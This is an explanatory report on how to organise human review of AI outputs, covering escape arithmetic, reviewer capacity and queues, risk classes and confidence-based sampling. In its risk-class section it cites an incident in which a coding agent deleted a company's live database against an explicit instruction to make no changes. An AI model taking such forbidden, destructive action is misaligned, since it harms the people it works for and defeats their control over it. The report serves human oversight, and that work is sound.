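# Human Review of AI-Generated Outputs: How to Organise It and What Limits It

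## What human review of AI outputs is and what industrial inspection offers it

In human review of AI outputs, a qualified person checks what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the output, correct it or send it back. Software teams, hospitals, law firms and engineering offices work this way to some degree, and lawmakers rely on it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act presumes reviewers who can scrutinise what they approve.

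Factories have faced a similar problem for about a century. Inspectors check a stream of mostly sound items to find the few defective ones. Engineers and psychologists have measured how well people do this and designed inspection procedures based on the results. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to reviewing AI outputs.

The reviewer's task depends on the output. For example, when a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix a fault, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that someone must approve before it is merged. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the agent may be Copilot, the site's own AI tool. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count, so another reviewer must approve the change. That reviewer need not always be human. GitHub's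 *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that since September 2026 a project can let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number, though the setting is off by default.

In diagnosis, by contrast, an AI system drafts a finding from a chest scan, and a radiologist decides whether to sign it. The scan and the patient's history give the radiologist all the evidence, but nobody will know for weeks or months whether a "clear" reading was right.

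The safety report is the longest of these outputs and probably the hardest to check. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had an AI tool draft one chapter of the safety case for a reactor test facility at Idaho National Laboratory, then gave it to nuclear safety analysts. The analysts found that the draft included emergency cooling systems and boric acid control, which are features of other reactor types but not of this design. One analyst objected to a power figure of 600 megawatts, although the facility was built for experimental reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Despite these errors, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the time of writing by hand. The tool ran on GPT-4o, already an old model by then, and newer ones would likely do better. According to the American Nuclear Society's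 *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the US Department of Energy's nuclear office intends to have AI write the drafts and experts refine and review them.

### How common it is

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected the best available figures on AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Among those with deployed systems who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs for correctness, and 52% used another AI model as a judge, often alongside the human check.

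Only 31 people answered that question, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Many respondents also came through the researchers' own professional networks. The 74% figure covers both experts who help test an agent during development and experts who approve its live outputs. The interviews do contain clear cases of live review. In one company, for example, engineers carry out a repair only after reading the agent's recommendation.

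Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents built on the company's models and found some form of human involvement in 73% of them, as classified by an AI model. The similarity to the 74% figure is a coincidence, because that figure counts teams, not actions. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, so human involvement was less common where the work is hardest to check.

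Ordinary users also check AI outputs. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults and found that about 75% of those who answered a question on checking checked outputs at least some of the time, for example by comparing the answer with other websites. In organised review, by contrast, someone decides who checks, how deeply, and what happens to an output that fails.

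### Counting what gets through

A defect is an error that matters for the output's intended use. The wrong reactor power is a defect, but the repeated acronym definitions that the analysts in Idaho complained about in the draft are only untidy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, recommends that companies log defects such as bugs, security vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, and record whether each was found during review, after review or only after production.

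An escape is a defect that passes the review and takes effect. Four quantities determine the number of escapes. The volume, V, is the number of outputs in a period. The defect rate, p, is the share of outputs that contain a defect. Coverage, c, is the share that a reviewer examines. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a reviewer who examines a defective output notices the defect.

There are V × p defects to begin with. Reviewers look at a share c of them and notice a share d of those, so they catch V × p × c × d. The rest get through:

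escapes = V × p × (1 − c × d)

Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them defective, and reviews every one with a detection probability of 0.8. Of the 20 defects, reviewers catch 16 and 4 escape. If they have time to review only half the outputs, c falls to 0.5, and they catch 8 defects while 12 escape.

The formula assumes that every defect a reviewer notices is properly repaired, and that defective outputs are as likely as any others to be reviewed. An organisation that sends its riskiest outputs to review first should do better than chance at selecting defective ones. For such an organisation, c has to mean the share of *defective* outputs examined, which nobody knows exactly.

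Naito points out that the organisation sees only the defects it catches, which is 16 in the example. If the reviewers tire and d drops to 0.4, they catch 8 and miss 12. The log then contains half as many defects as last month, and a manager reading it could easily conclude that the AI system had improved.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, in which they reject a correct output or change it for the worse. False alarms are not part of the formula, but they take up reviewer time and can far outnumber the real errors that reviewers find.

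### What inspectors miss

Industry has several ways of organising a check like this:

- Sampling inspection examines some items from a batch and decides from those whether to accept the whole.
- In formal software inspection, a small group reads a document or program closely, with assigned roles and a fixed procedure.
- Independent verification gives the check to people who did not make the product, and who may redo the calculation without looking at the original.
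- Audit examines the process and its records. Colin Drury, who spent a career studying inspectors, describes auditing in See, Drury and colleagues' *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* as inspection applied to systems.

All of these developed from the knowledge that inspectors miss things. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear weapons programme, reviewed inspection research from the 1950s onward for the laboratory's *Visual inspection* (2012). *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarises that review and gives common error rates of 20% to 30%, with misses more frequent than false alarms. Inspectors differ a great deal from one another, no defect is found by all of them, and the same inspector's detection rate drifts over time.

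Error rates as low as one in a thousand occur, but mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks, according to See and colleagues. Rates on harder tasks can be much higher than 30%. Liquid penetrant testing, in which a dye reveals surface cracks, has had detection rates of around 50% in some studies. *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater* (Leach and Morris, 1998) reports an experiment in which divers who inspected welds by eye had an error rate of 47%.

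See then ran an experiment in which experienced inspectors made errors even after training on the task. She recruited people who had inspected parts for at least a year at US nuclear weapons sites and trained them to 90% accuracy. The parts included thin foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that, across 140 parts, the 82 inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. The industry average for rejecting defective parts is 80%, which is the source of d = 0.8 in the worked example.

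At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000 outputs would catch 17 of the 20 defects but also reject 343 of the 980 correct outputs. Only about one in 21 rejected outputs would be defective. Reviewers of AI outputs will have a different false alarm rate, perhaps a much lower one, but a high detection rate means little without knowing the false alarm rate.

A single d also hides differences between types of defect. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from roughly 10% for some types to 90% for others. If reviewers caught 90% of one type and 10% of another, and the 20 defects were split evenly between the two, the average d would be 0.5 and 10 defects would escape, 9 of them of the same type. More review of the same kind would catch few of those 9. Having a second inspector check the parts about which the first felt unsure was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy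 in See's final analysis, although the early data had looked promising.

### How AI outputs differ from machined parts

An inspector checks a machined part against a drawing that specifies its diameter and tolerance. Many AI outputs have no such written specification. The Idaho analysts had no publicly available example of a safety report in the required format to compare the draft with, and Sinha Roy and colleagues recommended that the nuclear field develop a standard measure of quality for AI-generated documents. Code is closer to the machined part, because a program can fail a test. Competent reviewers can often disagree about whether a diagnosis or a safety argument has a defect at all.

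Outputs also vary in kind. Naito contrasts a reviewer with someone reading a thermometer, who already knows that the reading is a temperature and can check it against a standard. The reviewer of an AI text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, a calculation or an opinion, since each calls for a different test. The production process is also less steady, as the same prompt can yield different text on different runs. This makes it harder to judge a whole batch by a few items from it.

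Fluency also makes defects in AI outputs harder to see than a scratch on a part. A generative model writes equally smooth prose whether or not the content is accurate, and people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. *VADE* (2026), a study of model answers for professional tasks in finance and law, shows how this can weaken a check by reading. The researchers took 133 defects that had been found by independently reproducing the analysis and comparing the results. They gave the unrepaired versions, with the evidence, to an inspector who looked for defects directly. The inspector found 57% of the defects and missed 42 (32%) entirely, including 29 serious enough to have required a change to the core conclusion. The misses clustered in analyses that were internally consistent but whose evidence also supported a different reasonable answer. The test used only defects that reproduction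 had already caught, so it cannot show how many defects reading would find that reproduction would miss.

Finally, a machine can write faster than people can read. ExecutiveGov reported that software in an AI licensing project for a gas-cooled reactor turned a safety analysis into a 208-page draft. Naito cites Japan Patent Office figures showing that applications reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Length causes trouble even when the number of documents stays the same. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) argues that when a document grows but checking time does not, unsupported claims get diluted among supported ones, so a partial check provides some evidence about the whole document but cannot certify it.

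### Which term each limit changes

Human review has three recurring limits: too few reviewers, shallow review, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

Having too few reviewers lowers coverage. If each of the 1,000 outputs needs 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 250 hours. With only 125 hours available, c is 0.5 and escapes rise from 4 to 12. A manager who dislikes leaving outputs unread may tell staff to review everything in half the time. That keeps c nominally at 1 but lowers d. If d halves, escapes also rise to 12, because only the product c × d matters. A manager can tell from the records which outputs were not reviewed, but not which approvals were hasty.

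Shallow review and automation bias both lower d, but in different ways. Drury's model of inspection, which See and colleagues describe, splits the task into search, in which the inspector has to look at the right spot, and decision, in which the inspector has to judge correctly what is there. Shallow review is mostly a failure of search. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of depth on an AI model that reviewed AI drafts. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups in the source material, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The paper states that this is not direct evidence about people, but a human reviewer who never opens the source is in much the same position as the model with no lookups.

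Automation bias mainly affects the reviewer's decision. The reviewer reads the line containing the defect but accepts it because the system is usually right. The chance of catching a defect, d, can be roughly modelled as the chance of looking in the right place times the chance of judging correctly. If each is 0.9, d is about 0.8. Halving either one lowers d to about 0.4. More reading time could improve the search, but it might not help a reviewer who has already decided to trust the system.

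The terms also affect one another. A better AI system lowers p, but Naito notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. The number of missed defects may therefore not fall in proportion to p. If the defect rate in the example fell from 2% to 1% and detection therefore slipped from 0.8 to 0.6, there would be 10 defects instead of 20, but 4 would still escape.

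## Comparing the workload with the reviewers available

An organisation can work out with simple arithmetic whether its reviewers have time to do the job. Let V be the number of outputs that need review each week, L the reviewer time that one output needs, and C the hours of qualified reviewer time available that week. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Naito defines L as the time a review of the required depth takes, which may be longer than reviewers currently spend. A team that takes L from its own timesheets will always conclude that it has enough reviewers, because the timesheets record only reviews that fit into the hours available, whatever their depth.

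Suppose six reviewers can each spare 10 hours a week, so their total capacity, C, is 60 hours. They receive 150 outputs a week and need 30 minutes for each, which makes a load of 75 hours, 15 more than they have. They could let 30 outputs take effect unread, read all 150 in 24 minutes each, or hold 30 back every week.

The first two options can be compared using the 2% defect rate and 0.8 detection probability from the earlier example. In an average week, the 150 outputs contain 3 defects, and a full review would let 0.6 of a defect through. If reviewers leave 30 outputs unread, coverage falls to 0.8 and escapes rise to 3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or 1.08.

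How many defects escape when reviewers read faster depends on what they would have found in the last six minutes. If every minute of reading offers the same chance of finding a defect not yet found, early minutes find more than late ones. In that case d falls only to 0.72 and 0.83 defects escape, so reading everything faster is better than leaving 30 outputs unread. But if the reviewer needs the first 15 minutes to open the sources and understand the case, the cut leaves only 9 of the 15 useful minutes. Then d falls to 0.62 and 1.14 defects escape, slightly more than if 30 outputs had gone unread. The two options let the same number of defects escape when set-up takes about 14 minutes.

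Hurrying does the least harm when reviewers check short, self-contained outputs and the most when they check long ones that depend on other documents. It can also change reviewers' standards. Naito cites research which found that patent examiners with fewer hours per application granted more patents, with lower average validity.

Holding outputs back protects quality but creates a queue. After ten weeks, 300 outputs are waiting, and because the team clears 120 a week, a new output waits two and a half weeks. After a year, the wait is 13 weeks.

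### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Waiting times become long even when the load is below capacity, because outputs arrive unevenly and a reviewer cannot save an idle hour on Monday for a rush on Thursday. The busier the reviewers are, the less spare time they have to clear one rush before the next arrives.

In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles outputs that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If u is the share of the reviewer's time that the load fills, then

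average wait = L × u / (1 − u)

With 30-minute reviews, the average wait is 30 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 2 hours at 80%, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. These are hours of review time, so for someone who reviews 10 hours a week, 9.5 hours is almost a week. Waits are shorter when six reviewers share one queue, but they still rise steeply as the share of time the reviewers are busy approaches 100%. AI agents probably lengthen waits further, since one developer can start a dozen at once and receive all the results within the same hour.

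A team that wants to stay at 80% would therefore accept 96 outputs a week, although it has the hours for 120.

### Naito's result

The inequality covers a single week. Naito also worked out what happens over several years if the load keeps growing.

The volume of outputs and the review time per output can both grow. If volume rises by 20% a year and time per output by 8%, the workload rises by nearly 30% a year (1.2 × 1.08 = 1.296). At a constant annual growth rate g, the workload after t years is its starting value multiplied by (1 + g)^t.

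Naito assumes that hiring and training add about the same number of hours each year. If a is the yearly addition as a share of the starting capacity, then after t years capacity is its starting value multiplied by (1 + a × t). Finally, let s be the starting capacity divided by the starting load, so that s = 2 means twice as many hours as the team needs. The load catches up with capacity when

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

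Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)

The left side rises by the same amount every year, while the yearly increase in the right side keeps shrinking. The left side must therefore eventually overtake the right, however large s and a are.

Without hiring, a is zero and the time left is ln(s) / ln(1 + g). At 30% growth, doubling capacity adds ln(2) / ln(1.3) = 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years.

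Slowing the growth does much more. Take the six reviewers again, with 60 hours available, but suppose they start with a load of only 30 hours that grows by 30% a year:

| Policy | Years until the load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| No hiring | 2.6 |
| One more reviewer each year | 4.9 |
| Two more reviewers each year | 7.4 |
| One more reviewer each year, load growth cut to 15% | 13.3 |

### Where the argument could fail

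The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, so any doubt is about the assumptions. One assumption is that the load keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. Each person makes that jump only once, so growth might slow when everyone has adopted the tools. A large enough increase in review capacity would then meet the load permanently.

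There is even less evidence on how long each output takes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This suggests that AI-generated code takes more effort to review, though it does not show that the effort rises every year.

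Naito also limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. By contrast, the number of scans at a hospital depends on its number of patients, and a company that runs its own AI agents can run fewer of them.

The most serious objection is that AI could help reviewers too. If AI tools raise capacity at a compound rate h that is at least g, then by Naito's own mathematics the load need never exceed capacity. Naito replies that an accountable person must check any checking tool, because the tool can be wrong, and that AI assistance speeds up reviewers only by a limited factor.

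In 2026, AI systems improve every few months, and the improvements that increase volume could also speed up checking. But to offset 30% annual growth with the same staff, reviewers would have to cut their time per output by 23% every year. A 30-minute review would take 8 minutes after five years and about 2 minutes after ten. By then the tool would be doing nearly all the checking. That may be acceptable where a program can prove the output correct, a case Naito excludes from the argument. For other outputs, the organisation would have kept up with the load mostly by giving up human review.

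### Signs of scarcity in 2025 and 2026

The number of papers submitted to an academic conference can double in a year. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the new rules, the public list of submissions reached 1,665. If only one member read each paper, the 99-member programme committee would still have about 17 papers per member, compared with 8 at the old volume.

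Other conferences in the field grew by 50% and 66% in a year, according to the same document. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000. If a load triples every year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets less than eight months of growth.

Software security provides a more detailed example of a review queue. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). People normally check each finding twice. Outside security firms confirm that the flaw is real, and then the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, assess and fix it.

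Both the outside reviewers and the maintainers have fallen behind. By early November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or 17%. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic's count for 22 May, posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), was 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the November figures as 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

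VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen explains that this figure counts flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied when the flaw was reported.

Even the figure of 629 reflects more than a shortage of reviewers, because maintainers need time to write and release a fix as well as to check the report. Some reports will never lead to a patch because they are wrong. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. The 19 rejected reports still took time to check. Waiting also wastes work. VulnCheck argues that the longer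 a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first, and it counted two duplicate findings in September and more than 1,600 in November.

At first sight, agent-written pull requests seem to be a counterexample, because human review of them became more common while agents were spreading. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull request histories of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to near the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%.

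Whether agent-written code gets more oversight than human-written code depends on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer tells an agent what to build, looks over the result and merges it, the developer could be seen as reviewing the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Suppose that for 100 agent-written pull requests, a second developer reviews 45, only the developer who started the agent looks at 40, and nobody looks at 15. The review rate is 85% if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer and 45% if they don't. If a second developer reviews 65% of human-written pull requests, agent-written code is reviewed more often than human-written code by the first definition and less often by the second.

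Agarwal and colleagues found this reversal in their own data. They also report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. GitHub's approval rule follows the stricter definition and does not count that developer's approval. The figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, and projects merged agent code several times faster than human code. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that individual reviewers grew more lenient over time.

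### How fast the supply of reviewers can grow

Hiring is slow when the work needs expertise. In the United States, a radiologist spends four years in medical school and usually another five in training. A hospital that decides today to train more radiologists will have them in the mid-2030s. Training also takes time from current reviewers. If each of the six reviewers spends one hour a week teaching a trainee, capacity drops from 60 hours a week to 54 until the trainee can review alone.

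Existing reviewers may also lose skill if AI does the work they used to practise on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI, before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI system for spotting such growths. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

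If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors' detection probability fell by about a fifth. The same relative drop would take a reviewer from 0.8 to about 0.63.

Critics doubted that lost skill caused the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study was observational and could not rule out such explanations. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The result is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, but it is a reason to measure reviewers' unaided performance regularly.

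If skill does fade, reviewers can keep it up by doing some of the work themselves, without AI. Spending one hour in ten this way would take up another 6 hours of the team's time each week.

### Bringing the load back within capacity

Since hiring is slow and helps only for a while, many institutions now limit submissions. STOC allows each author at most five submissions for 2027. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12. ICLR allows 20, but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field.

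These limits restrict each author but not the number of authors, and AI brings in new authors. ICLR received 60,000 submissions even with its limits in place, though nobody knows how many it would have received without them. Naito points out that limiting the number of submissions can also make each one longer, because applicants with only a few chances have reason to put more into each.

Naito tested the options in a simulation with assumed growth rates. If the review time per output did not grow, a limit on submissions kept the load within capacity for the full 30 years, while hiring alone failed in 94.5% of runs. If review time per output grew by 10% to 40% a year, a limit alone did worse than hiring in most runs, partly because Naito assumed that running the limit would take money from hiring. Adding a charge for long and complex submissions gave a median gain of three years over hiring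 alone, but that advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the charge within about six years.

Another remedy is to make the submitter do more of the checking. STOC requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* treat a missing video as a withdrawal and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Making the video takes the author hours, but reviewers need not watch it, so it takes up their time only if it is useful.

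Software projects are moving in a similar direction. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review and found that few objected to AI-written code as such. They wanted each change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". They also cite a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, with 74% of those policies requiring human involvement.

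AI can also write the explanation and the tests, which weakens this remedy. A requirement protects reviewers only if it is hard to automate, which is presumably why STOC wants a human author visible on screen. A requirement can also shut out newcomers, who have less time and fewer colleagues to help them.

Anthropic has moved the checking of reports from the sender to the recipient in one of its services. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic's human capacity to validate findings had become a bottleneck. Enrolled projects receive reports that no person has reviewed. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports. Maintainers with spare capacity get warnings sooner, but the total amount of checking does not fall.

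The remaining remedy is to produce fewer outputs. This is the simplest option for an organisation that runs its own AI systems, and it works immediately. The team of six could set its agents to stop when, say, 40 outputs are waiting and start again when the queue is shorter. The organisation loses only the output that nobody had time to check.

Slowing down is harder when delay is dangerous. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) commits the company to agreeing on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project. It also cuts the time before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Maintainers may therefore agree to the pace of reports but still have only a third as long as before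 to deal with each serious one.

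## Choosing which outputs to inspect: risk classes and sampling

The team of six can properly review 120 of its 150 weekly outputs. The earlier calculation assumed that the 30 unread outputs were as likely as the others to contain a defect, and that their defects would do as much harm. The team can instead choose to skip the outputs in which a defect would do the least damage. It still needs to check a few of these, or it won't know how many defects they contain.

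### Scoring risks

Engineers often rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes it, analysts first list what each part of a system should do and how it could fail, such as a bearing that cracks. They trace the causes and effects of each failure and score it for severity, likelihood and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. They then multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and give attention first to the failures with the highest numbers.

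The list of failures is useful, but multiplying the scores is unsound. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

The ranking can depend on how the team numbers its scale. Suppose failures A and B are equally hard to detect. A scores 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood, while B scores 3 for both. Multiplying the scores ranks B higher, by 9 to 8. If the team had numbered its severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, A would rank higher, by 16 to 12.

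Very different risks can also get the same number. Quality Digest compares a failure that scores 10 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 3 for detectability with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240. The factory catches almost all cases of the severe failure before shipping, but any that escape can kill a customer. Most cases of the mild one reach customers and at worst annoy them. The car industry has since dropped the multiplication. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes a handbook, written by American and German industry bodies, that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority". These tables give the most weight to severity, then likelihood, then detection.

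Experts also disagree about the scores themselves. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which risk priority numbers, the products of these scores, varied by a factor of ten. Emert and colleagues still use the numbers, but only to compare checks within one workflow, not to estimate harm to patients. They listed 44 ways in which proton therapy, a radiation treatment for cancer, can go wrong, and scored the same workflow with no patient-specific checks and with each of three kinds of check. Checks of the machine's log files cut the total score by 40%, physical measurements by 35% and an independent recalculation of the dose by 9%. A team could compare two ways of reviewing AI outputs this way, but it shouldn't release outputs unread because their risk priority number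 falls below some cut-off.

### Sorting outputs into classes

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, avoids multiplication altogether. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and test software, and it uses five criteria to decide how much such a system may do without approval:

- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
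- Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the AI system, such as a test that it did not write.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or whether the action changes the AI system or its safeguards.

An AI system may act alone if the action has minor consequences, can be undone quickly, can be checked independently and has little exposure to attackers. If the action fails one of these conditions, the system may still act within limits that a person has set, and people audit a sample afterwards. A person approves each action that has serious consequences or is hard to undo, if there is time to review it properly. When no independent check exists and either the consequences are serious or the exposure to attackers is high, the system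 only advises. Only people may change the requirements or the limits.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo wastes only time and money. The paper describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. The company limited the damage by restoring its data from a snapshot.

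Six outputs might be sorted like this:

| Output | Main reason | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the code that checks passwords | A flaw is serious, and attackers will look for it | Full |
| Chapter of a reactor safety report | Serious consequences, and no test covers the whole argument | Full |
| Chest scan read as clear | A missed tumour may grow for months | Full |
| Routine update of a software library | Tests cover it and the system can restore the old version, but a fault could affect many users | Sampled |
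| Refund of less than $50 | Errors are cheap, but customers may try to manipulate the system | Sampled |
| Grouping of duplicate security alerts | Nothing is deleted, and staff can ungroup the alerts | Automatic release |

An output's risk class depends on the circumstances as well as the type of output. A library update belongs under full review if nobody has tested whether the old version can be restored. Ghanem likewise allows a live server to be isolated without individual approval only if the team has tested automatic restoration. An organisation can therefore save reviewer time by making more of its actions reversible.

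Some actions meet the criteria for both sampled and full review, such as one that has serious consequences but is easy to undo and well tested. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the person accountable for the system. Ghanem also warns that physical systems need separate treatment because their errors are often impossible to undo, so the paper doesn't cover the scan or the reactor report.

When even the full-review class is too large, the team has to decide what to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the outputs most likely to be wrong are not always the best choice, because priority should also depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it would do and how long the review takes. A rough measure is

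value of a review = chance of a defect × chance of catching it × cost if it escapes

Suppose two outputs each take 30 minutes to review. The first has a 10% chance of a defect that would cost $1,000, and the reviewer would catch it half the time, so reviewing it saves $50 on average. The second has a 4% chance of a defect that would cost $5,000, and the reviewer would catch it 90% of the time, so reviewing it saves $180 on average. There is limited evidence that ranking outputs by expected savings works better in practice than ranking them by risk alone. In the paper's own benchmark, with time to review 20% of outputs, the two rankings nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by expected savings did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers could correct.

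### Using the model's own confidence

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. An organisation can release outputs above a threshold and send the rest to reviewers.

How well a confidence score identifies the outputs that need review depends on where the score comes from. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several scores on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all of them to reading-comprehension questions. About 19% of the answers were wrong. When the model rated its own answers, it used only eight different scores, which hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state did much better. With a target of 95% accuracy among released answers, it could release about 62% of all the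 answers.

The 38% of answers left for reviewers would contain about 84% of the errors. In the formula for escapes, c would be 0.84, compared with 0.38 if reviewers read the same number of answers chosen at random. But about 3% of all answers would still be wrong and take effect unread. The classifier was also less reliable on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) reports a smaller gain in a clinical task, where a model sorted patients' drugs into successive lines of treatment. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they chose at random, 62% if they started with the model's least confident answers, and 45% if they used a specially calibrated score to choose.

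All these methods leave some errors among the confident outputs. In a financial test in *Pinocchio* (2026), 27 of the 571 outputs in the "reliable" group (4.7%) were wrong. On hard tasks, most of the confident outputs can be wrong. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) gave small models a multilingual reasoning test and found that 63% to 86% of each model's most confident fifth of answers were wrong, depending on the model.

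Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) asked GPT-6 to choose the better of two responses and state its confidence. Between 25% and 41% of its errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. A reviewer who read only the verdicts below 0.9 would miss those errors.

Spending most of the review time on answers that look uncertain can be a mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of choosing financial answers for review. For one model, a policy that spent 80% of the review budget on uncertain-looking answers caught 16% of the confident errors, while ranking every answer by a signal from inside the model caught 26%.

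Reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of confident outputs too. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. Reviewers read all 100 low-confidence outputs and find 20 defects. If they read none of the others, the overall defect rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. If they also read 100 of the 900 confident outputs, chosen at random, and find 2 defects, they can estimate that the 900 contain about 18, for a total of 38, or 3.8%. This estimate is still rough, because 2 defects in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from 2 to about 60 among the 900.

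*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this calculation works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only divide the outputs into groups. In the paper's simulations, 200 checks gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when they were divided among the groups in proportion to group size. Checking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points.

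### How acceptance sampling works

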